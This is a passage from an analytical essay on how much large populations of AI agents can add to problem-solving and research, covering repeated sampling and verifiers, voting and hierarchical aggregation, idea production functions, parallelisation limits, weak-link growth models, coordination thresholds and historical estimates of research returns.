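If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, at least one of a thousand tries will succeed 63% of the time, and with five thousand tries this rises to more than 99%. A vote among the same thousand agents would almost certainly choose a wrong answer. Search can therefore let a group of copies solve a problem that any one of them would nearly always fail.

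But the number of tries needed rises quickly with difficulty. If a proof requires ten correct choices in a row, each with a 50% chance, one try in 1,024 succeeds on average. With twenty such choices, about one in a million does, so doubling the number of copies allows for only one more step. If the checker can test each step as soon as an agent proposes it, however, the twenty-step proof takes an average of about 40 tries at single steps. Breaking a problem into checkable pieces can therefore save more work than a vast number of copies could do.

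*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated tries, found that models from the same family needed roughly the same multiple of tries to raise their success rate from one given level to another. The better models started at a higher success rate but still had to multiply their tries to improve further.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every problem, which can make extra copies look much more useful than they are. Suppose a model has no chance on 80% of problems and a 0.1% chance per try on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.02%. With that average, the formula gives an 86% success rate after 10,000 tries per problem. The true figure is 20%, and no number of copies will raise it. A language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "no chance" means a chance too small for the copies available. If one try in a hundred million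 would solve a problem, a million copies have only about a 1% chance of solving it.

The checker also has to be good. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explains that some agent must produce a correct answer, and then the checker must rank a correct answer highest. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. If *p* is 0.001, a thousand tries will produce on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass the check. A user who picks one of these at random has about a one-in-eleven chance of being right. Ten thousand tries would produce about ten right answers and a hundred accepted wrong ones, leaving the user's chance the same.

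### When the best member counts and when the average does

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, the best member determines the result, as when one person in a team solves a riddle and the others recognise the solution. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgements, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses this distinction to work out how much copies of one model can achieve. It treats voting as a way to handle disjunctive tasks when no perfect checker is available.

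| How the group combines its answers | What it approaches as copies are added |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker picks out a correct answer | Success on every question where the model has any chance at all |
| The most common answer wins | Success on every question where the right answer is the model's most common one |
| The group averages its estimates | The model's own bias on each question |

They tested these predictions on 13 small open-weight models in groups of up to 30. On grade-school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time. In groups of 30, at least one agent was right on 54% of problems, so a perfect method of picking out correct answers would have raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Going from 2 agents to 30 raised the accuracy of voting by only 0.3 points. Across all the tests of voting, the theory predicted the group's accuracy to within half a point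 on average.

For a compensatory task, the researchers used rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. One agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 32% of the time, and the average of 30 agents did so 33% of the time. Bias on individual questions made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even an infinite number of agents could have removed at most about 13%. At least one of the 30 agents was within a factor of ten in 57% of cases, but averaging cannot identify which one.

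Voting may help current agents more than the test's main result suggests, because most of the tested models had to give their answer before their reasoning, whereas today's agents usually reason first. The two models that did reason first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting, probably because different lines of reasoning made their errors less alike. Voting still can't produce the right answer when the model's most common answer is wrong.

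Many real tasks have a checker that is neither perfect nor useless. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes such cases with a number *s* between 0 and 1 for how well the group can recognise its best answer. The expected quality of the result is *s* times the quality of the best answer plus (1 − *s*) times the average quality. At *s* = 1, any new member who might do better than the rest is worth having. At *s* = 0, a new member who is worse than average only drags the result down, so the best team is the single best agent. (The Hong–Page theorem, a well-known result about diverse groups, also depends on the group having an effective way to combine its members' answers.)

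A group can raise *s* by examining the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where agents' arguments diverge and uses a model to judge which branch has better support. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system found the right answer in 65% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 82% on a harder mathematics contest. Such cases made up a small part of the total, so the gain over voting across all problems was only about 3 percentage points.

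### Layers of agents and a fixed budget

The discussion so far has ignored the work of pooling the group's answers. Some agent has to read them, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If its limit is a million tokens and each report takes 1,000, one coordinator can handle at most 1,000 agents. A larger group needs layers, like a company in which teams report to managers and managers to directors. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses what happens when each coordinator takes a majority vote and passes the result up.

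Suppose the agents at the bottom are only slightly better than chance. Each layer multiplies their small advantage by:

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)*g*)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors within a team, and *g* is the boost from a vote among independent agents, which is 1.5 for teams of three. γ is 1 minus twice the chance that a coordinator misreads a vote, so if coordinators misread one vote in ten, γ is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.4, α is then 1.04, and the advantage grows from layer to layer until it levels off. With a correlation of 0.6, α is 0.96, and the advantage shrinks at every layer until the final decision is no better than a coin toss. In that case, adding more agents at the bottom makes the decision worse because it requires more layers. In this example, α falls below 1 when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

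Even when layers help, the same money might be better spent on letting one agent think for longer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a layered group's advantage over chance grows in proportion to *N*^*s*, where *s* is now log α divided by the logarithm of the team size. A single agent's advantage grows in proportion to its computing budget raised to a power β. The group is the better investment only if *s* is greater than β. With teams of three, a correlation of 0.4 and no misread votes, *s* is about 0.24, so ten times as many agents would multiply the advantage by about 1.7. If ten times as much computing would multiply a single agent's advantage by more than that, the single agent would be the better investment.

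Liu and colleagues checked their thresholds in simulations built on the same assumptions, so the thresholds for real agents may differ. The comparison also concerns voting, and a good checker would change it because the group would then need only one correct answer to reach the top.

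## Growth models: what more researchers and workers add

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares doubling the inputs to ordinary production with doubling the inputs to research. A country that doubles its workers, machines, land and every other input to making goods can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does. Doubling the inputs to research might not double research output, because ideas are nonrival and the new researchers might only repeat the work of the old ones.

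Even in ordinary production, output doesn't grow in proportion to labour unless the other inputs grow too. A common textbook approximation makes output proportional to *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and *L* is labour. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 52%, because the new workers have to share the old equipment. A thousand times as much labour with the same capital would still raise output 63-fold.

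### The idea production function

For research, growth economists usually start from a formula that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. With *S* for the number of researchers, the version in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *S*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. In a model of AI research, it could be how much work an algorithm gets out of a given chip.
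- d*A*/d*t* is the pace of progress, or how much *A* rises per year.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ is the duplication exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If it is below 1, they partly repeat each other's work, so the pace less than doubles.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A*^(−β). With a β of 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to an eighth unless the number of researchers rises.

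Suddenly multiplying the number of researchers in a field by 1,000 would raise the initial pace of progress 1,000-fold if λ is 1, 178-fold if λ is 0.75, and 32-fold if λ is 0.5. Economists disagree about the values of λ and β, which they have to estimate from the historical record.

The faster pace doesn't last, because the larger workforce soon uses up the easier ideas. Adding up progress over *t* years with a constant number of researchers gives:

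*A*^β = *A*₀^β + β × δ × *S*^λ × *t*

Here *A*₀ is the level of technology at the start. After a long time the starting level hardly matters, and *A* is roughly proportional to *S*^(λ/β). With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, a thousand times as many researchers would therefore reach technology only ten times as advanced as the original group would have reached by the same date. With a λ of 0.5, their technology would be 3.2 times as advanced.

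The table below uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3, and assumes that technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year with the original researchers.

| Years | Technology with the original researchers | Technology with 1,000 times as many | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 31.1 | 9.9 |

In one year, the larger group makes as much progress as the original group would in a thousand. But its growth rate falls from 1,000% a year at the start to 32% after one year and about 3% after ten. If λ were 0.5, a year of the larger group's work would match only 32 years of the original group's, and technology would be about 25% better after that year instead of three times better.

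### When research supplies its own researchers

In this example the extra researchers arrive once, from outside. AI research could keep adding more, because better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. In the simplest case, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of agents, so *S* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, the growing workforce can't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the last.

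If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 6.3 years. Economists call this a singularity, or explosive growth. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the forecast is useful only as a claim that progress would speed up enormously before something stopped it.

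A technology's history gives some evidence about which case applies. When technology grows at a steady rate, *S*^λ and *A*^β must grow equally fast, so the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If algorithms had improved by 30% a year while research inputs grew by 20%, the ratio would be 1.5, and automating the research would lead to an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from the empirical evidence that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI research.

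The workforce could also grow quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, or slightly longer if we exclude growth that comes from spending more on hardware. With a λ of 0.5, they would make progress about 4 times as fast.

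### A limit on how many can usefully work at once

Under the standard formula, a research group with enough people can reach any pace, however small λ is. With a λ of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in pace takes a million times as many researchers. Trammell thinks it is implausible that adding people could raise the pace without limit. His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times.

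He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology to the model. It covers anything that helps more researchers work in parallel, such as a simulator that lets many engineers test changes to the factory at once, or Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. If *P* is the number of researchers who can work usefully at one time with current tools, the formula uses the smaller of *S* and *P* in place of *S*. With a *P* of 10,000, a million agents would make progress no faster than 10,000.

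The outcome of automating research then depends on how quickly *P* improves:

1. If *P* grows at least as fast as the research workforce, it never holds progress back, and the standard forecast is unchanged.
2. If *P* grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, growth still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. If *P* improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, say from 2% to 10% a year, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

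The historical test for an explosion is no longer enough by itself. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion. If they have improved faster, an explosion is possible but also depends on *P*. There is little historical evidence about *P*, because no field has suddenly had a thousand times more researchers than it could organise, and Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger obstacle.

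One limit is that some steps have to wait for others. If a project needs 30 two-day rounds of experiments, and researchers need the results of each round to design the next, the project takes at least 60 days. More chips would let more projects run side by side, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten this one. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently sequential.

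A laboratory can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once, either. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion weights, each with only two possible values. The model has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and a device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The thinking also needs coordination. A million researchers need a million plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from each other's results, shift towards promising directions and fit the pieces together. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much better at this than people. New copies can start with the same weights and context, so they don't need years of education or months to settle into a team, and they can exchange code, experiment logs and other machine-readable results directly. Switching from human to AI researchers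 could therefore raise *P* a great deal, but only once, and a fast-growing population of agents could still reach the new limit.

Copies that start from the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell accepts that AI researchers are now much less diverse than human teams and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. But he expects this to change, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. With enough investment in fine-tuning, and in models that keep learning as they work, he thinks a developer should eventually be able to make a team of agents more varied than a human team of the same size. He offers no demonstration of this prediction.

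AI could also speed up research without any increase in headcount. Trammell mentions that copies presumably won't leave to found rival companies, and that each copy could become better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill that forecasters call research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that as models improve at this, the progress they get from a given amount of experimental computing doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability. An existing forecasting model had assumed about 8 points. Better taste alone produced an explosion in 51% of simulations with the old figure and 88% with the new one. This result relies on the recent trend continuing, but it shows that a limit on useful headcount wouldn't necessarily stop an explosion.

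The assumption on which Trammell and the standard forecasts differ is whether the number of researchers who can usefully work at once will keep up with the number available. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the group size at which new members start to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

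### Weak links

The models so far treat research as one kind of work, but both research and production consist of many different tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study an economy in which every task is necessary and more of one task is a poor substitute for another. A task that improves slowly is a weak link, because it limits the output of the whole process however well the other tasks are done.

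For two equally important tasks, their formula for output *Y* is:

*Y* = (½*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task that the firm completes, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. Tasks are weak links when σ is less than 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to the harmonic mean:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*Y*₁ + 0.5/*Y*₂)

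Suppose a firm designs and fits kitchens, half of its staff do each job, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are both 1. The firm then starts using AI agents that can produce any amount of design work for free. The first term in the brackets falls to zero, so output rises from 1 to 2, and adding more design agents can't raise it further. If the designers retrain as fitters, *Y*₂ doubles and output reaches 4.

Jones and Tonetti first used their model to explain American growth since 1950. They found that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023,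 even though the machines already in use would have kept improving.

Jones and Tonetti then projected the model forward. Growth accelerates for at least the next 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more, but it accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They tried three assumptions about the distant future. In the first, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, people always do a few of the tasks, and long-run growth falls to the rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of income going to the owners of machines settles at a constant level. The three paths look very similar for the first 75 years, so this forecast depends much less on whether AI can eventually do everything than on how quickly it takes over tasks in the meantime.

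That is also the least certain part of the forecast. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in the past, and warn that this is the weakest part of a "very preliminary" paper whose numbers are likely to change. The model also relies on the history of machines such as tractors and computers, which took decades to spread. If agents can take over office tasks in a few years, the figure of 4% by 2040 could be far too low.

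### Feedback between sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result. Its model divides the economy into sectors, and research in one sector helps the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

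A simplified example shows why links between sectors matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software. The next gain is 0.36%, then 0.22%, and the follow-on gains die away after adding about 1.5% in total. Now suppose each 1% improvement in software also improves chips by 0.5%, and each 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. The initial 1% then leads to gains totalling 1.1% across the two sectors in the next round and 1.21% in the one after, and the gains keep growing, even though neither sector could sustain an explosion alone.

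In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that weak links don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

In both papers, then, slowly improving tasks hold back growth, and growth can lead to further growth. The papers differ mainly in how fast automation happens. Jones and Tonetti base its speed on the past, when machines replaced people gradually, whereas the simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts with software research that is already fully automated. Full automation, the assumption a sceptic would question first, makes a large difference in a model with weak links, because even a few remaining human tasks limit a sector's output.

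### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Tadepalli also thinks the standard formula is wrong for AI research because it counts researchers by adding them up, which means enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. In the terms used earlier, the formula measures throughput but not reach. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre model could match a much better one.

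In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's, and AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research the agents produce per unit of computing power on the tasks they can do, so a gain in efficiency is like a larger population of agents. (Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise models the gains from AI in terms of the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.)

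If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest, even unlimited agents can raise a laboratory's research capacity by a factor of at most:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, an unlimited number of agents that can do half the tasks would raise capacity at most 5.9-fold. If they can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 366-fold, but with a λ of 0.5 that would make progress only about 19 times as fast. Adding copies brings the laboratory closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires agents that can do more of the tasks. Greater capability alone isn't enough, because a fixed number of chips then has to cover more tasks.

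An explosion with no extra chips or people therefore requires both efficiency and the limit set by the remaining human tasks to grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of ideas. Tadepalli measures the growth of each as a return, the number of times it doubles when the total amount of past research doubles, and both returns have to be greater than 1.

Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from METR's measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return on capability was 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency was 1.07, just above the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the growth model many times with inputs drawn at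 random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs.

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

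The model is incomplete in ways that could move the answer in either direction. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion. It also keeps the number of chips fixed, whereas Davidson and colleagues let a growing economy pay for more research. The time horizons come from software and research tasks with known completion times, which may be easier for AI than the rest of a researcher's job.

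### Coordination thresholds

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) apply the question to AI in *Organizing Intelligence*. They distinguish competence, how well an agent does its own tasks, from coordination, how well it works with others. In their model, greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while better coordination changes how large a firm can usefully become.

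As a firm grows, its members can specialise more and build on each other's work, but each of them also has more colleagues to keep up with. In the paper's worked example, a coordination score *c* summarises the balance between building on colleagues' work and the strain on attention. If *c* is below 1, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

| Coordination score | Best size of firm |
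|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In the example, human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, and twelve of them produce more in two firms of six than in one firm of twelve. AI agents with a score of 0.78, the average for people in the example, do best in firms of about seven copies. Making those copies superhuman at every task would increase their output but not change the best firm size.

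Output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows if the score is above 1. Imas and colleagues call AI with such a score "supercooperative". If the market is large enough, a single giant firm ends up with almost all the production, because splitting it into smaller firms would raise costs. If the score is below 1, a larger market has more firms. The value of 1.75 in the formula is an illustration, but the threshold at 1 also holds in the paper's general model.

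Copies have some advantages that might take them past the threshold. They can hand over their complete working state and pursue the same objective, whereas people have limited attention, find some of their knowledge hard to put into words and have their own careers to think about. But tests cited by Imas and colleagues suggest that current agents are well below the threshold. Output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team increased its output by only 39% to 60%. Imas and colleagues note that these figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, and that regulation, competition between AI providers and capacity shortages would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a real market.

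Copies also lack the variety that makes human teams productive. For example, a coder might score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. If a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, either person alone has a competence of 1.8, while the two together have a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would have a competence of 3, which is higher than either person's but lower than the pair's. Adding copies wouldn't raise its competence, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

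Extra copies can lower pay even below the threshold. When Imas and colleagues add AI that is about as good as the average person working alone, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs. But the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one copy, because the new supply makes the product cheaper. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment in the real economy.

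The threshold affects the size of firms much more than the total supply of ordinary goods. If seven copies work well together and seventy don't, an owner can run ten separate firms of seven and get ten times the output, as long as enough customers want the product. Research groups have less to gain from splitting up, because ten teams that never coordinate may all make the same discovery.

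## The economic record: populations, researchers and invention

The growth models don't specify the values of λ and β, so economists have tried to estimate them from historical data. The human population grew more than 40,000-fold between a million years ago and 1990, and the number of researchers has risen since at least the 1930s. Both increases are evidence about what additional minds contribute, but only when each mind belongs to a different person.

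### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two assumptions. One is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Since ideas are nonrival, a population twice as large then improves everybody's technology twice as fast. The other comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. As Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe his theory, better technology before the industrial era made people richer only temporarily, and eventually left a larger population that was not much richer. Together the assumptions give:

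growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α)

Here *p* is the population, *g* is inventiveness per person, and 1 − α is land's share of output, perhaps a third. With that share, a 1% improvement in technology can support about 3% more people. In Kremer's model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, whereas the doublings would be evenly spaced if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population.

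| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The population would have taken about 15,000 years to double at the growth rate of 10,000 BC, and 34 years at the rate of the 1960s. Across 37 periods, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight.

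In 1960, three electrical engineers had extrapolated the same pattern, presumably as a joke, to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Kremer's fuller model allows for slowing population growth, because in it parents have fewer children once they become rich enough.

The early figures are rough, since they come from archaeology rather than censuses. Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the link between population and growth. If historians counted too few people in one period, growth into the next would look too fast, and small populations would seem to grow quickly. A worse problem would be historians filling gaps using a theory like his. But the estimates in his main source seem to be based on a different assumption, that populations jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, and three other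 sets of estimates also show growth rising with population.

Cause is harder to establish. Better technology increases the population, so the two would rise together even if the extra people invented nothing. Each technological advance may simply make the next one easier. Kremer calculates that, to match the population data if population size had no effect on invention, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold when technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. He accepts that the relationship between technology and its growth rate could have changed recently, but finds this less plausible than his own explanation.

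### Regions that rising seas cut off

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have advanced fastest.

By 1500 the four regions' technology ranked in that order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools. The probability of four regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 24.

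Kremer then chose the value of *g*/(1 − α) that gave the right population density for the Old World and used it to predict the others:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. Kremer suggests several reasons, including errors in the estimated starting population and differences in land quality. He also suggests that his simple equation for research may be wrong.

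The comparison is better evidence of cause than the world totals, because the sea, not their own inventions, separated these peoples. But it covers only four regions, and a bigger landmass has more climates, more wild plants and animals to domesticate, and more neighbouring societies to learn from, as well as more people. The Old World's lead could therefore reflect the variety of its places and peoples as much as the size of its population.

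The theory also does not imply that more populous countries should be richer. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world. He thinks institutions may matter more than population size when comparing countries, or over short periods.

### How much research it takes to keep growth steady

Most people in Kremer's data never did any research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) focuses on those who did. It divides a technology's growth rate by the number of "effective researchers" working on it, calculated as total research spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker. A company that spends $100 million on research when such a worker costs $100,000 counts as having 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

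Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, as they define it, fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. They also examined other industries, products and firms, using measures such as crop yields and life expectancy, and reported falling research productivity wherever they looked.

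The trends also give a value for β, which equals the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology if λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy between 1930 and 2015, when research effort grew by 4.3% a year and β was 3.1. With that value, each time technology doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes 8.6 times as many researchers.

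For chips the result is very different. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, reports that chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort doubled about once a decade, or 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, so each doubling of density raised the research requirement by only about 15%. The 18-fold rise looks alarming because the researchers achieved so many doublings. (A doubling of chip density is also a different thing from a doubling of the whole economy's productivity, so the two values of β aren't directly comparable.)

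### Plenty of patents, slower firms

Dividing growth by research effort combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. If new regulations or weaker competition slowed the economy, measured research productivity would fall even if researchers were as inventive as before. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures the two steps separately, using patents linked to Census records for private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

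Their data show the same puzzle, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did measures that count only citations from other firms or only "breakthrough" patents. Ordinary patents per dollar fell among large listed companies, which earlier researchers had often relied on. These companies produced a shrinking share of patents as invention moved from manufacturing towards information and professional services.

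The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. In the late 1970s, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that firms shared regardless of their patents did decline, especially after the early 2000s.

Fort and her co-authors say that their estimates are not causal and that patents are only a subset of ideas. Part of the disagreement is about what "harder to find" means. Suppose 1,000 researchers find 100 ideas every year. Those 100 ideas are 10% annual growth when the world has 1,000 ideas, but 1% when it has 10,000. Bloom's measure would show a 90% fall in research productivity, while ideas per researcher would stay the same. This distinction doesn't settle the disagreement, because Fort and colleagues report that the total stock of patents also grew at a rising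 percentage rate, though with much more research spending.

The reason for the firms' slowdown matters for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, argues that the ideas from Amodei's country of geniuses might not produce a boom. It suggests that new methods now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that slower growth of the labour force has meant fewer start-ups, and that big companies use political connections to protect themselves. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

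Jones has a competing explanation for the same period. American research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 but only 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014, and growth in the research workforces of Europe and Japan slowed as well. If progress depends on a growing number of researchers, progress should have slowed too. Adding AI agents that invent would help directly if Jones is right, but many of their ideas would go unused if the Economic Innovation Group is right.

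### Estimates of the duplication exponent

Economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β from long-run trends. They need a further assumption to estimate λ itself, or cases where research inputs changed by different amounts, such as across firms or countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects many earlier results, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis in which Sequeira and Neves pooled such estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns.

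| Evidence | λ | Initial pace with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and research in the United States, studies from 1988 to 1993 | 0.12 to 0.34 | 2 to 10 times |
| Growth model fitted to the United States and Germany, 2004 | 0.10 to 0.48 | 2 to 28 times |
| Long-run trends in international data, 2006 | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Patents in OECD countries, 2000 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 to 355 times |
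| Average in the meta-analysis | about 0.2 | 4 times |
| Values that Bloom and colleagues assume | 0.75 or 1 | 178 or 1,000 times |
| Kremer's world population data, with modern growth rates | 1.2 | 4,000 times |

A range from 2 to 4,000 is almost useless for forecasting, but the low and high figures measure different things. Most of the low ones compare a firm's or country's research with its own patents, usually over a few years or decades. They leave out what other firms and countries learned from the work. They also include cases where extra money raised researchers' pay instead of funding more researchers. The meta-analysis found higher values when economists measured research by staff, and it also found some evidence of publication bias.

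Kremer's figure of 1.2 comes from the whole population over a very long time, during which a larger society can specialise and build cities where inventors can meet. He derived it by assuming that the same equation fits both prehistory and the modern economy, and it is paired with a β of 0.6.

The short-run estimates are probably the better guide to the effect of a sudden increase in researchers. The firms in Fort's data fit this range. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, the same percentage increase in spending brought about 4.8% more.

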